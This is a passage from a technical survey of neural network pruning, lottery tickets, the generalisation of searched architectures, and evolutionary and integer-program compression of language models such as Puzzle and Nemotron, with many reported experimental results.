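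The procedure worked less reliably on larger networks. It found no tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Frankle and Carbin raised the rate gradually at the start of training, the procedure found tickets that matched the parent with as little as 1.5% of its weights. In ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, they found tickets at a reduced learning rate but never at the usual one.

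### Training pruned architectures from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether a pruned network needs anything from the original network besides its pruned architecture. For architectures produced by seven pruning methods, they compared fine-tuning the inherited weights, which is the usual practice, with training from new random weights. To make the comparison fair to the small networks, they allowed longer training from scratch, up to about as much computation as the original network's training had used.

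The table gives some of their ImageNet accuracies. A channel is the output of one pattern detector in a convolutional network, so removing channels makes the network narrower.

| Parent | What pruning removed | Parent's accuracy | Inherited weights, fine-tuned | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Channels, shares set by hand | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.91% |
| VGG-11 | 50% of channels, chosen across layers | 70.84% | 68.62% | 71.18% |
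| VGG-16 | 60% of single convolutional weights | 73.37% | 73.63% | 73.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% of single convolutional weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 74.91% |

When pruning removed channels, the inherited weights were no better than random ones and often worse. If an engineer decides in advance what share of each layer to remove, the resulting shape doesn't depend on which channels the algorithm picks, so the engineer doesn't need to train the large network. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) randomly removed an equal share of channels from every layer. New random weights did as well as the inherited ones, or better, at every level of compression.

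Pruning can still be a useful way to find an architecture. Liu and colleagues used a pruning algorithm to choose how much to cut from each layer of VGG networks, and the resulting architectures matched the accuracy of evenly cut ones with only a fifth as many weights. This often gave no advantage in ResNets and DenseNets, probably because the algorithm cut their layers almost evenly.

When single weights were pruned instead, training from scratch mostly matched fine-tuning on the small CIFAR photographs. On ImageNet it usually fell short, by more than a percentage point for ResNet-50, so the inherited weights helped there. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, including its own, beat retraining from random weights, especially methods that adjust the weights and the mask together. The 2018 result therefore applies to the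 pruning methods of its time and might not hold for others.

Liu and colleagues also seemed to contradict Frankle and Carbin, because their networks trained well from any random start. They traced the disagreement to the learning rate. When they removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights in one cut and trained the rest at a low learning rate, the network reached 90.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its original starting weights and 89.71% from new ones. At the usual, higher rate, the figures were 91.83% and 91.69%, a difference within the variation between runs. Both are better than any result at the low rate.

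Frankle and Carbin replied that they found the same result in VGG-19 up to 80% sparsity, the highest level for which Liu and colleagues had data on that network. Above 80%, the networks with new weights steadily lost accuracy, while tickets stayed accurate up to 98.5% sparsity. The two sets of results are compatible if a moderately pruned network has enough spare weights to learn from almost any starting values, and only a very sparse one needs favourable ones.

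### Subnetworks that need no training

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) analysed the lottery ticket procedure and found "supermasks", masks that make a network with random weights perform better than guessing without any training. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis goes further and proposes that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as the trained full network. The subnetwork's weights keep their random values, so learning consists only of choosing which weights to delete.

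In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) searched for such subnetworks with a genetic algorithm. It started with a population of 100 masks, each with one bit per weight. In every generation, the algorithm combined pairs of masks, flipped a random bit in about a tenth of them, added some new random masks and kept the best 100. It ranked masks by performance on the training data, using sparsity to break ties. Finally, it deleted any remaining weight that could be removed without reducing accuracy.

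On a simple task, separating two interlocking crescents of points, the largest of four networks came close to 100% accuracy. The smallest, with 80 weights, ended about nine percentage points below a trained network. Better results from larger networks are expected under the hypothesis, because larger random networks contain more subnetworks to choose from. The method did less well on 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits. With a network of 5,550 weights, the evolved masks averaged 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for edge-popup, which uses gradients to search for masks, and 98.1% for ordinary training.

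These masks show that a network's structure can encode nearly everything it learns, at least at this scale. However, a mask of 5,550 bits isn't an especially short description. It uses about four bits per training image, which is too many for the Occam bound to guarantee anything, so the evidence that the masks generalise comes from the held-out test.

### What a ticket preserves

Masks are hard to interpret in ordinary networks, so Bebchuk and Shavit studied tickets in a toy model where one can read the features directly. Their networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, evaluate logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". After training, a neuron that counts towards a "yes" has positive weights on all four variables of a clause, while one that counts against has one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. Multiplying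 two weight matrices reveals the codes, which aren't visible in the raw weights because the network mixes its inputs before they reach the hidden layer.

In a typical example of the ticket procedure, the dense network reached 97.8% accuracy after training. Keeping only the largest quarter of the hidden-layer weights, at their trained values, cut this to 72.5%. With the same connections reset to their random starting values, accuracy was 85.6% before retraining. Each entry in a code is a sum over many weights, and deleting three quarters of the weights had changed the sums so that many codes were correct. Training the sparse network then raised accuracy to 96.3%.

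The retrained network often carried the code for a given clause on a different neuron from the dense network. In this run, one neuron would have ended up with four codes, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. The ticket preserved a family of codes that was enough to cover the formula, but not individual neurons' roles. Bebchuk and Shavit say they have explained tickets only for small networks that compute logical formulas. If larger networks are similar, a retrained ticket could match the dense network's accuracy while arranging the computation differently, and an explanation of the dense network that named particular neurons would not be correct for the ticket.

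A network may also contain many usable subnetworks, at least for some kinds of training. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, fine-tuned language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the model's answers and training makes correct ones more likely. They trained a random 1% of the weights and left the others at their pretrained values. With nearly all of 20 random subsets, this worked as well as training every weight, although any two subsets overlapped by only about 0.5%. Performance held up when they trained as little as roughly 0.05% of the weights, but dropped sharply at 0.01%.

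The proposed explanation is that each step of this training changes the model's behaviour very little, and only a few dozen independent directions in the space of weights matter for such small changes. Adjusting almost any large random sample of weights can move the model in those directions. But the fine-tuned models are not compact, because the other 99% of the weights still take part in every calculation. The experiment shows that the change from fine-tuning can be small, but not that the weights that stayed fixed can be deleted.

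Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that winning tickets probably exist widely but have little practical use. Finding one requires training the dense network first, and attempts to identify tickets in advance have made limited progress. They think the lottery ticket hypothesis is most valuable for improving general theories of sparsity and training, and they quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that people should no longer treat lottery tickets as a research area. The hypothesis is about which small networks can learn, so it doesn't explain why pruning a trained network would improve its performance on new data.

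### Why pruning can raise test accuracy and then lower it

Frankle and Carbin described the rise and fall of test accuracy as pruning increases as "Occam's Hill". On this view, the full network is too complex and overfits, while an extremely pruned one is too simple. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether having fewer weights causes the rise.

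Their pruning method keeps the trained weights after each cut but restarts the learning-rate schedule, so a heavily pruned network has trained many times longer than its parent. They also gave dense networks the same training without deleting any weights. On CIFAR-10, the dense VGG-16 networks generalised as well as the pruned ones at every pruned size down to 1% of the weights, so with correctly labelled data the improvement came from the extra training. Loss on the training examples also fell at the best sparsity, which one wouldn't expect if pruning helped by limiting overfitting. Extra training can't fully explain the results for Frankle and Carbin's tickets, because rewinding restarts each ticket's training from the beginning.

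Pruning reduced errors on new data when some of the training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues replaced 15%, 30% or 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random wrong ones. Pruning VGG-16 to the best sparsity then lowered its test error by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points, respectively. The dense network had fitted the false labels almost as well as the true ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher. In the pruned network that difference was 1.38 to 2.97, because it had learned most of the true labels but not many of the false ones. Longer training without pruning gave test errors 3.6 to 34.2 points higher than pruning did. Narrower dense networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from having fewer weights, whether through pruning or a narrower design.

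When some training labels are false, further pruning can either raise or lower test accuracy. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with 20%, 40% or 80% false labels and removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. At low sparsity, the pruned networks performed like the unpruned ones. With further pruning, test accuracy fell while the networks could still fit nearly all the training labels, true and false. Then, generally above 90% sparsity, they could no longer fit the false labels and test accuracy rose, often well above that of the unpruned networks. With still more pruning, too few weights remained to learn even the true labels, and both training and test accuracy collapsed. Test accuracy fell, rose and fell again even when the researchers chose the weights to delete at random.

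Results from Jin et al. offer a possible reason for the first fall. In some of their networks, light pruning slightly lowered the loss on the false labels, so the networks were memorising them a little better. He et al. considered two other explanations. They found evidence against the popular one, that pruning leads training to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. When they restored the deleted weights of highly sparse networks and gently continued training, the networks soon left their sparse solutions and overfitted badly. They prefer an explanation based on how far the weights move from their starting values. On handwritten digits, that distance peaked where test accuracy was worst, but on CIFAR-100 it had no clear peak.

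The first fall may matter little in practice. He and colleagues did not clearly see it without false labels, and it nearly vanished when they used each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Similarly, Jeffares and van der Schaar write that stopping training early, as practitioners often do, tends to remove ordinary double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks get larger.

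### Pruning under distribution shift

All these tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, checked whether a network that survives pruning on ordinary test data also survives it on data that have shifted. They defined a network's prune potential on a data distribution D as the highest sparsity at which pruning does almost no harm on D:

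prune potential = the largest sparsity for which (pruned network's error on D) − (parent's error on D) ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.5 percentage points. They always compare the pruned network with its parent on the same data, so a shift that hurts both networks equally does not change the prune potential.

They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and used Pascal VOC to train a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They pruned these networks step by step with four methods, repeating the full training schedule after each cut. Two of the methods delete single weights, and the other two delete filters, the pattern detectors that produce channels. To test the networks on shifted data, they added random noise to the test images and used standard sets of images corrupted by blur, fog, altered brightness and similar changes. They also used newly collected test sets, including ObjectNet,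 a difficult alternative to ImageNet's own test images.

The table shows the prune potential under simple magnitude-based pruning. The last column averages over all the corruptions.

| Network and data | Pruned parts | Ordinary test data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
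| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

VGG16 can be pruned to 98.0% sparsity and still match its parent's accuracy on ordinary test data, but only to 80.9% on corrupted images, which means keeping almost ten times as many weights. WRN16-8, a wide network, needs only about twice as many weights on corrupted images as on ordinary data, even though the two networks have the same prune potential on ordinary data.

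The results also varied a lot between corruptions, which the averages don't show. For ResNet20, JPEG compression made almost no difference, while several kinds of noise brought the prune potential close to zero, so that any pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. People could still recognise the noisy images easily.

Even a small loss of accuracy can give a prune potential of zero, because the half-point margin is strict. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured how much higher each network's error rate was on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. For ResNet20, deleting weights increased this gap by upwards of 2 percentage points, and deleting filters increased it by upwards of 3. Heavier pruning generally made the gap larger and less predictable. An increase of a few points is modest for a photo-sorting program but could matter a good deal for a self-driving car.

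The pruned networks had these problems even though they still behaved much like their parents. To measure this similarity, Liebenwein and colleagues blanked out pixels in 2,000 images one at a time, starting with the least informative, until only the 10% that mattered most to the parent's decision remained. The pruned networks could classify the images confidently from these pixels, but a separately trained dense network with the same architecture as the parent could not. The parent could also classify images from the pixels that mattered most to its pruned versions. On 1,000 images with random noise, the pruned networks matched the parent's labels more often than the separately trained network did.

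Pruning thus preserves some of how the parent makes decisions that ordinary retraining does not reproduce. The similarity declined as sparsity increased, and at 98% sparsity, where ResNet20 had lost accuracy, the informative pixels no longer carried over. A pruned network can also be closer to the parent than another network is and still differ from it on many individual decisions, so this comparison sets a low standard of fidelity.

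Training on corrupted images can restore some of the lost robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine kinds of corruption mixed into the training and retraining images, and tested on other kinds. ResNet20's prune potential then stayed at around 85% on average, although it was still much lower for some corruptions. As Liebenwein and colleagues point out, the test was fairly easy because the training images included noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and the test corruptions were further examples of these four types.

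*A Winning Hand* (2021) was more optimistic, concluding that compression can make networks more robust to shifted data. The compressed networks that matched or beat their parents came from methods in the style of lottery tickets, which either search for a mask among random weights or rewind the weights, or only the learning-rate schedule, after each cut. Conventional fine-tuning and gradual pruning did not give the same benefit. The choice of method doesn't explain why Liebenwein and colleagues were more pessimistic, because they also kept the trained weights and restarted the learning-rate schedule after every cut. The conclusions differ because *A Winning Hand* looked for compressed networks at least as robust as their parents, while Liebenwein and colleagues measured how far pruning can go before a network falls more than half a point behind its parent. Their WRN16-8 could lose 95.7% of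 its weights before it fell that far behind on corrupted images. The two papers don't contradict each other, but together they rule out any simple rule that pruning helps or harms robustness.

Both papers are from 2021 and study image networks that are tiny by present standards, so their figures do not show how much of a current language model one can safely remove. Liebenwein and colleagues recommend a testing procedure that does not depend on network size. They suggest holding back a whole type of data as well as a set of examples, and comparing the pruned network with its parent on both. They advise against pruning at all when nobody can foresee how the data might shift.

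## Do searched architectures work on new data?

Searched architectures usually work on new data of the same kind as the training data, but they tend to score lower on it than they did during the search. Every search compares many candidates on the same validation data, which inflates the winner's score. In several careful comparisons, searched architectures did little better than architectures drawn at random.

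### Why the winner's score is too high

A validation score equals a network's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which examples are in the validation set. If a network classifies 90% of all images correctly, its score on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. For a network chosen before it is scored, the error is about equally likely to raise or lower the score.

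Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates that are all exactly 90% accurate, with independent errors of this size. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 91%. On new images it will get 90%. The average excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.46 points for 10 to 0.75 for 100, 0.97 for 1,000 and about 1.5 for a million. The Occam bound for 1,000 candidates at δ = 0.01 is 2.4 points, which is looser because it must hold with at least 99% probability, not just on average.

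In a real search the candidates usually face the same validation images, and an unusually hard set lowers every score without changing the ranking. Only the errors that differ between candidates can mislead. Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, both normally distributed, then on average only this share of the winner's lead is real:

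τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the candidates differ as much as the errors do, half of the lead disappears on new data.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random architectures from a popular search space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best architecture reached 97.56%. They also trained 32 random architectures twice, with different random seeds. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.68, so retraining the best architecture would probably erase roughly a third of its half-point lead over the average. This estimate excludes any further loss from luck with the test images, because both runs used the same ones.

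Measuring the winner once on separate test data corrects the reported number but doesn't help the search choose a better network.

### How much the search adds

By 2019 there were many search algorithms but few fair comparisons with simple ones. Two leading methods were ENAS, which uses reinforcement learning to propose architectures, and DARTS, which represents the choice between operations as numbers that gradient descent can optimise. Both save time by weight sharing. They train one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork, and score each candidate with the shared weights instead of training it separately.

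Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared these methods with two kinds of random search. One kind trains random architectures briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times longer, and repeats. The other trains shared weights on random architectures, then uses those weights to score a few thousand more. They allowed about as much computation as DARTS needs. The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and on CIFAR-10, and lower is better in both columns.

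| Search method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best network only) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The earlier random baseline looked weak because it included only 8 architectures for text and 24 for images. Early stopping allowed random search to try more than 300 for text and more than 700 for images with the same computing budget as DARTS.

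The differences between methods are also about as large as those between runs of one method. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with shared weights on text with new random seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs gave average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, and the table shows the best run. They had also chosen that run's final architecture from four trials by its test error, so the test images had already been used for selection.

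Short training can also misrank architectures. In a rerun of DARTS, Li and Talwalkar trained four finalists on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The architecture that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, 2020) found that weight sharing can distort the ranking of candidates so badly that it no longer reflects their true performance. It also found that leading search algorithms performed on average about as well as a random policy.

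Yang and colleagues tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they took eight architectures from the search and eight random ones from the same search space, and trained them all in the same way. The searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. NSGANET, the only evolutionary method, was 0.48% worse than random on CIFAR-10, where researchers usually tune their methods, but better on all four other datasets, by up to 2%.

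The training procedure mattered much more than the search method. Yang and colleagues trained random architectures on CIFAR-10 with and without common improvements, such as hiding parts of the images or training for longer. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the simplest and most elaborate procedures, whereas the best search method gained 0.69 points over random sampling. With the full procedure, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. The search space also helped, because its human designers had fixed the overall layout so well that even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points.

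### Local search and evolution

Random sampling is a weaker baseline when the aim is a compact network, because small networks can be rare in the search space. In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) built a search space of image classifiers with 14 positions. Each position holds a small block, a larger block or nothing, which gives 208,537 distinct networks. A random draw leaves all 14 positions empty about once in five million tries, and nearly empty networks are almost as rare. Den Ottelander and colleagues scored every network in advance, using shared weights, so that they could compare search algorithms with little computation.

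Their local search works as follows:

1. Draw a random network, and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Go through the positions in random order. At each one, try every option and keep the one with the highest α × accuracy + (1 − α) × efficiency.
3. Start again from a new random network with a new α.

A higher α favours accuracy over low resource use, so repeated runs with different values of α cover the whole range of trade-offs. Local search clearly beat random search. On CIFAR-100, the better of two evolutionary algorithms did slightly better than local search on the validation images. On the test images, local search was ahead of both evolutionary algorithms between about 100 and 18,000 evaluations, but there was no significant difference when the search ended at 100,000. Part of what the evolutionary algorithms gained on the validation images was due to chance.

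*Evolutionary Neural Cascade Search across Supernetworks* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2022) found the same thing in a search for cascades. A cascade runs a small network first and uses a larger one only if the small one is unsure. The search chose networks from a pool of a few hundred and set the confidence thresholds for moving on to the next network. Evolution found significantly better cascades than random search on the validation data, but the overall difference on test data wasn't significant. The most accurate cascades from evolution and random search had test accuracies of, respectively, 82.72% and 82.66% on ImageNet, 88.96% and 88.91% on CIFAR-100, and 98.60% and 98.61% on CIFAR-10.

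Chebykin and colleagues blame overfitting to the validation set. A tiny advantage may remain, since their threshold for significance was strict. For ImageNet, they had to validate on a separately collected set of images, so a slight distribution shift could explain some of the loss. Random search replaced evolution only in the last step. The networks in the pool came from an earlier evolutionary search, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution was useless overall.

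### Growing small networks

These studies searched among fairly large networks. An older approach starts with very small networks and adds parts only when they help. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published the best-known method, NEAT, in 2002. It starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, and mutations then change weights, add connections, or insert a neuron into an existing connection. A new neuron usually lowers a network's performance until its weights have adapted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their own species. It also numbers each new connection so that it can match corresponding parts when it combines two parent networks.

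Stanley and Miikkulainen tested generalisation on a control task in which a cart must balance two poles without information about their speeds. The evolved networks succeeded from an average of 286 of 625 new starting positions. But a network had to succeed from at least 200 of them to count as a solution, so the same test was also used to select the networks.

In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha took the emphasis on structure further with weight-agnostic networks, in which every connection has the same weight. The search scores each architecture by its average performance over several values of that weight, and also favours architectures with few connections. On handwritten digits, a network from this search got about 82% right with a random shared weight, and about 94% after ordinary training of the individual weights. A simple linear classifier gets about 92%, so the result is better evidence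 of how much an architecture can encode than of how to build a good classifier. The evolved networks of Lan and colleagues, which minimise description length, also start small, but their objective penalises each added part by the exact length of its encoding.

### Searching for a smaller version of a language model

Training thousands of large language models from scratch to compare their architectures is impractical, so current methods start from one trained model and search over ways to make it smaller. Each candidate takes its weights from that model.

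EvoPress (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) searches for the best way to distribute a fixed amount of compression across a model's layers. Each mutation compresses one layer more and another less, so the total stays the same. The algorithm scores all the offspring on a little text, then repeatedly keeps the better ones and scores them on more text until one is left. The score measures how far a candidate's predictions differ from the parent's. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (Xu and Yu, 2026) explains that EvoPress takes this approach because rating each layer separately relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. In one example from the EvoPress paper, removing more parts from an already pruned Llama model improved its perplexity.

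A candidate that performs well immediately after pruning may not be the best one after further training. DarwinLM, a 2025 method by Tang, Sieberling and colleagues that removes whole components, therefore trains candidates briefly before choosing between them. Each generation of its evolutionary search has several rounds of training and testing, with fewer candidates and more data each time. The resulting models outperformed Sheared LLaMA, an earlier family of pruned models, using a fifth as much training data after pruning.

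### Choosing one block per layer

Puzzle, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, avoids scoring whole candidate models. It treats each layer of the parent as a slot for which there are several replacement blocks, such as a narrower version or no block at all. The method has three steps:

1. Build the alternatives for each layer. In a common version of this step, each new block trains to reproduce the original block's output from the original block's input.
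2. Put one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and record the damage.
3. Choose one block per layer so that the total damage is as small as possible within a limit on running time or memory.

If cᵢ is the block chosen for layer i, s its damage score and t its cost, the third step is to minimise

s(1, c₁) + s(2, c₂) + … + s(n, cₙ)

subject to

t(1, c₁) + t(2, c₂) + … + t(n, cₙ) ≤ T

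where T is the limit. This is an integer program, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist. Xu and Yu studied models with 12 layers and eight options for each layer, including the original block. That makes about 69 billion combinations, but the method needs only 84 measurements, and the solver finishes in seconds.

The first formula assumes that the damage from several replacements is the sum of the damage from each one alone. This assumption may fail for at least two reasons. First, a replacement block is trained on the parent's activity, so once earlier layers have changed, it receives inputs that were not in its training data. Second, Xu and Yu measure damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the compact model gives every answer the same probability as the parent and grows as the probabilities move apart. For small changes, it grows with the square of the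 change, so two replacements that each shift the outputs equally in the same direction together cause four times the damage of one, even if the blocks don't affect each other.

### When the damage doesn't add up

Xu and Yu tested the assumption by also measuring 1,389 pairs of replacements. For each pair they computed the interaction, which is the damage from both replacements together minus the sum of the damage from each alone, and added these interactions to the quantity the solver minimises. They then trained the resulting networks for 2,000 steps to imitate the parent. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for three image classifiers built from transformer layers. Each cell gives the accuracy of the additive choice, then that of the choice that accounts for pairs. The budget is the network's running time as a share of the parent's.

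| Budget | DeiT-S (parent 79.9%) | DeiT-B (parent 82.0%) | Swin-T (parent 81.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74.3%, 75.5% | 79.3%, 79.9% | 80.4%, 80.3% |
| 60% | 72.8%, 72.0% | 75.5%, 77.1% | 80.0%, 80.0% |
| 55% | 63.2%, 70.2% | 69.8%, 75.6% | 79.5%, 79.5% |
| 45% | 56.5%, 63.1% | 55.0%, 71.1% | 75.8%, 77.0% |
| 40% | 43.0%, 60.5% | 49.2%, 63.8% | 74.0%, 74.1% |

Adding up the scores works well for mild compression but fails suddenly in the two DeiT models once the budget drops below 60%. The main cause seems to be the removal of parts from several adjacent layers. Each removal appears to do little harm alone, and the additive formula doesn't account for the extra harm of combining them. Xu and Yu added a rule that allowed removals in at most two of any three adjacent layers. At budgets of 55% and below, this reduced the gap between the methods from 5.8–17.5 points to 0.7–5.2 points, almost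 entirely by improving the additive choice. The rule can also change how many parts are removed and where, so adjacency may not be the whole explanation.

The failure resembles the inflated scores of winning candidates, because the solver picks the combination with the lowest predicted damage, which favours combinations whose damage the formula underestimates. The formula ranked random networks with two to six replaced blocks well, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.89 between predicted and measured damage. Among DeiT-B networks close to a good solution at tight budgets, the correlation was between −0.19 and 0.11. A predictor that ranks random candidates well can therefore be nearly useless for making the final choice.

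Healing (further training) repaired most of the damage in Swin-T but not in the DeiT models. At a 45% budget, the additive choice for Swin-T was 16.6 points behind before healing and only about 1 point behind afterwards. In the DeiT models, the gaps at the three tightest budgets were still 3.3 to 9.9 points after 10,000 training steps. Attention in the early layers takes up much of Swin-T's running time, so both searches mostly removed attention there and kept the rest of each block. In the DeiT models, the additive search removed many whole blocks.

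A bad choice was easier to see on data from outside the fine-tuning set. In one experiment, Xu and Yu fine-tuned on only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which hid most of the damage on images from those classes. For DeiT-S at a 55% budget, the additive choice was 3.6 points behind on new images from the 100 classes, but 24.6 points behind on all 1,000.

The study's language model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. At 75% of the parent's running time, the additive and pairwise choices both had a perplexity of 23.4, compared with 16.9 for the parent. At 60%, perplexity was 60.9 for the additive choice, which had removed attention from nine adjacent layers, and 32.5 for the pairwise choice. Their average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests differed much less, at 45.4% and 46.6%, partly because such a small model is close to guessing on some of them.

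Measuring complete candidates avoids the additive assumption but doesn't remove the problem of healing. On DeiT-B, Xu and Yu compared a large evolutionary search with their own search, which measures far fewer candidates. At budgets of 50% and below, the networks evolution found were 5 to 33 points more accurate before healing. After healing, their lead was under 0.3 points at 50% and 45%, but still 2.3 to 4.1 points at 40%. This supports DarwinLM's decision to train candidates before comparing them.

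### Iterative Puzzle and a 75-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA's Iterative Puzzle addresses the same problem by making several smaller cuts. After each cut, it heals the model and remeasures all the replacement scores so that they reflect the changes already made. Within each round, it still adds the scores up. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) used it to cut the language model Nemotron-3-Super from 120.7 billion to 75.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA released the compact model in July 2026.

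The parent has 88 blocks. Forty are mixture-of-experts layers, eight are attention layers, and forty are Mamba layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token. The compact model keeps all 88 blocks in the same order. Bercovich and colleagues shrank it in three rounds:

1. They cut the expert weights to 75% of the original and the Mamba summary from 128 channels to 96, then healed the model on 24 billion tokens.
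2. They cut the expert weights to 60%, then healed it on 43.2 billion tokens.
3. They halved the average number of experts that process each token, then healed it on 52.8 billion tokens.

Each round healed the model by distillation from the original parent. The integer program distributed the cuts very unevenly over the expert layers. The parent uses 22 experts per token in each of these layers, and the compact model uses between 4 and 18. When the experts' widths are also counted, the most heavily cut layer keeps 8.7% of its original expert capacity per token and the least heavily cut keeps 62.3%.

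Bercovich and colleagues also made the whole cut in one step to test whether the rounds helped. The three-round model averaged 69.05 on ten benchmark scores, against 68.48 for the one-step model, and was better on seven, equal on one and slightly worse on two. The small difference fits Xu and Yu's findings, since their failures came mostly from removing parts of adjacent layers and no block disappears here. Bercovich and colleagues don't say how much they trained the one-step model after the cut, so some of the gain could come from training rather than from measuring the scores again.

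After the last round, they distilled the model further on up to 100 billion tokens of longer texts. Compression had reduced software engineering performance the most, so they finished with reinforcement learning on software engineering. They trained the model first on single steps of tool use, then on complete tasks in an isolated environment, with up to 200 turns per task. This reinforcement learning had a small effect. The table compares the final model with its parent, both at 16-bit precision.

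| Benchmark | What it tests | Parent | Compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| AIME25, no tools | Competition mathematics | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| GPQA, no tools | Graduate-level science | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 82.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing faults in real software | 59.5 | 56.9 |
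| TauBench V2, average | Customer service with tools | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Arena-Hard-V2 | Open-ended requests | 72.8 | 68.6 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | Using very long texts | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-ProX | Knowledge in many languages | 79.5 | 77.5 |

Across all 23 scores, the compact model is lower on 20, equal on one and higher on two. Most of the losses are between 1 and 3 points, and the largest is 4.2 points on Arena-Hard-V2. Some of the losses could individually be noise, but noise alone would not lower 20 of 23 scores. The compact model does let a server generate 1.6 to 2.1 times as much text at the same speed per user.

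These results are good evidence that the finished model keeps most of its parent's measured abilities, but much weaker evidence that the search found a good architecture, because the final scores combine the effects of search, distillation and reinforcement learning. Training can hide large differences in how well a model was pruned. Bercovich and colleagues pruned the Mamba layers in two ways, choosing channels either by their contribution to the output or at random. Right after pruning, the first model averaged 68.8 on a set of benchmarks and the second averaged 7.4, but distillation closed the gap. Isolating the value of the search would require a comparison model with the same training and the same total size, whose expert layers were shrunk evenly or by a random allocation. Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for image classifiers, but it would take a lot of compute at this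 scale.

Selection bias may also have inflated the scores somewhat, because several benchmarks in the final table, including GPQA and LiveCodeBench, were also used to compare designs during development. The inflation is probably small, since only a handful of designs were compared.

Scores close to the parent's don't show how often the two models agree. The 2.6-point gap on SWE-Bench would result if 2.6% of tasks were solved only by the parent and the models matched on the rest. It would also result if 15% were solved only by the parent and 12.4% only by the compact model. Distillation pushes the compact model towards its parent's predictions, so agreement may well be high, but Bercovich and colleagues don't report how high. They do report that a component that uses the parent's internal activity to guess several tokens ahead worked about as well on the compact model without retraining. That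 suggests that the internal activity stayed similar, but the compact model itself checks those guesses, so their success rate doesn't measure agreement with the parent.

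## How much behaviour changes when accuracy does not

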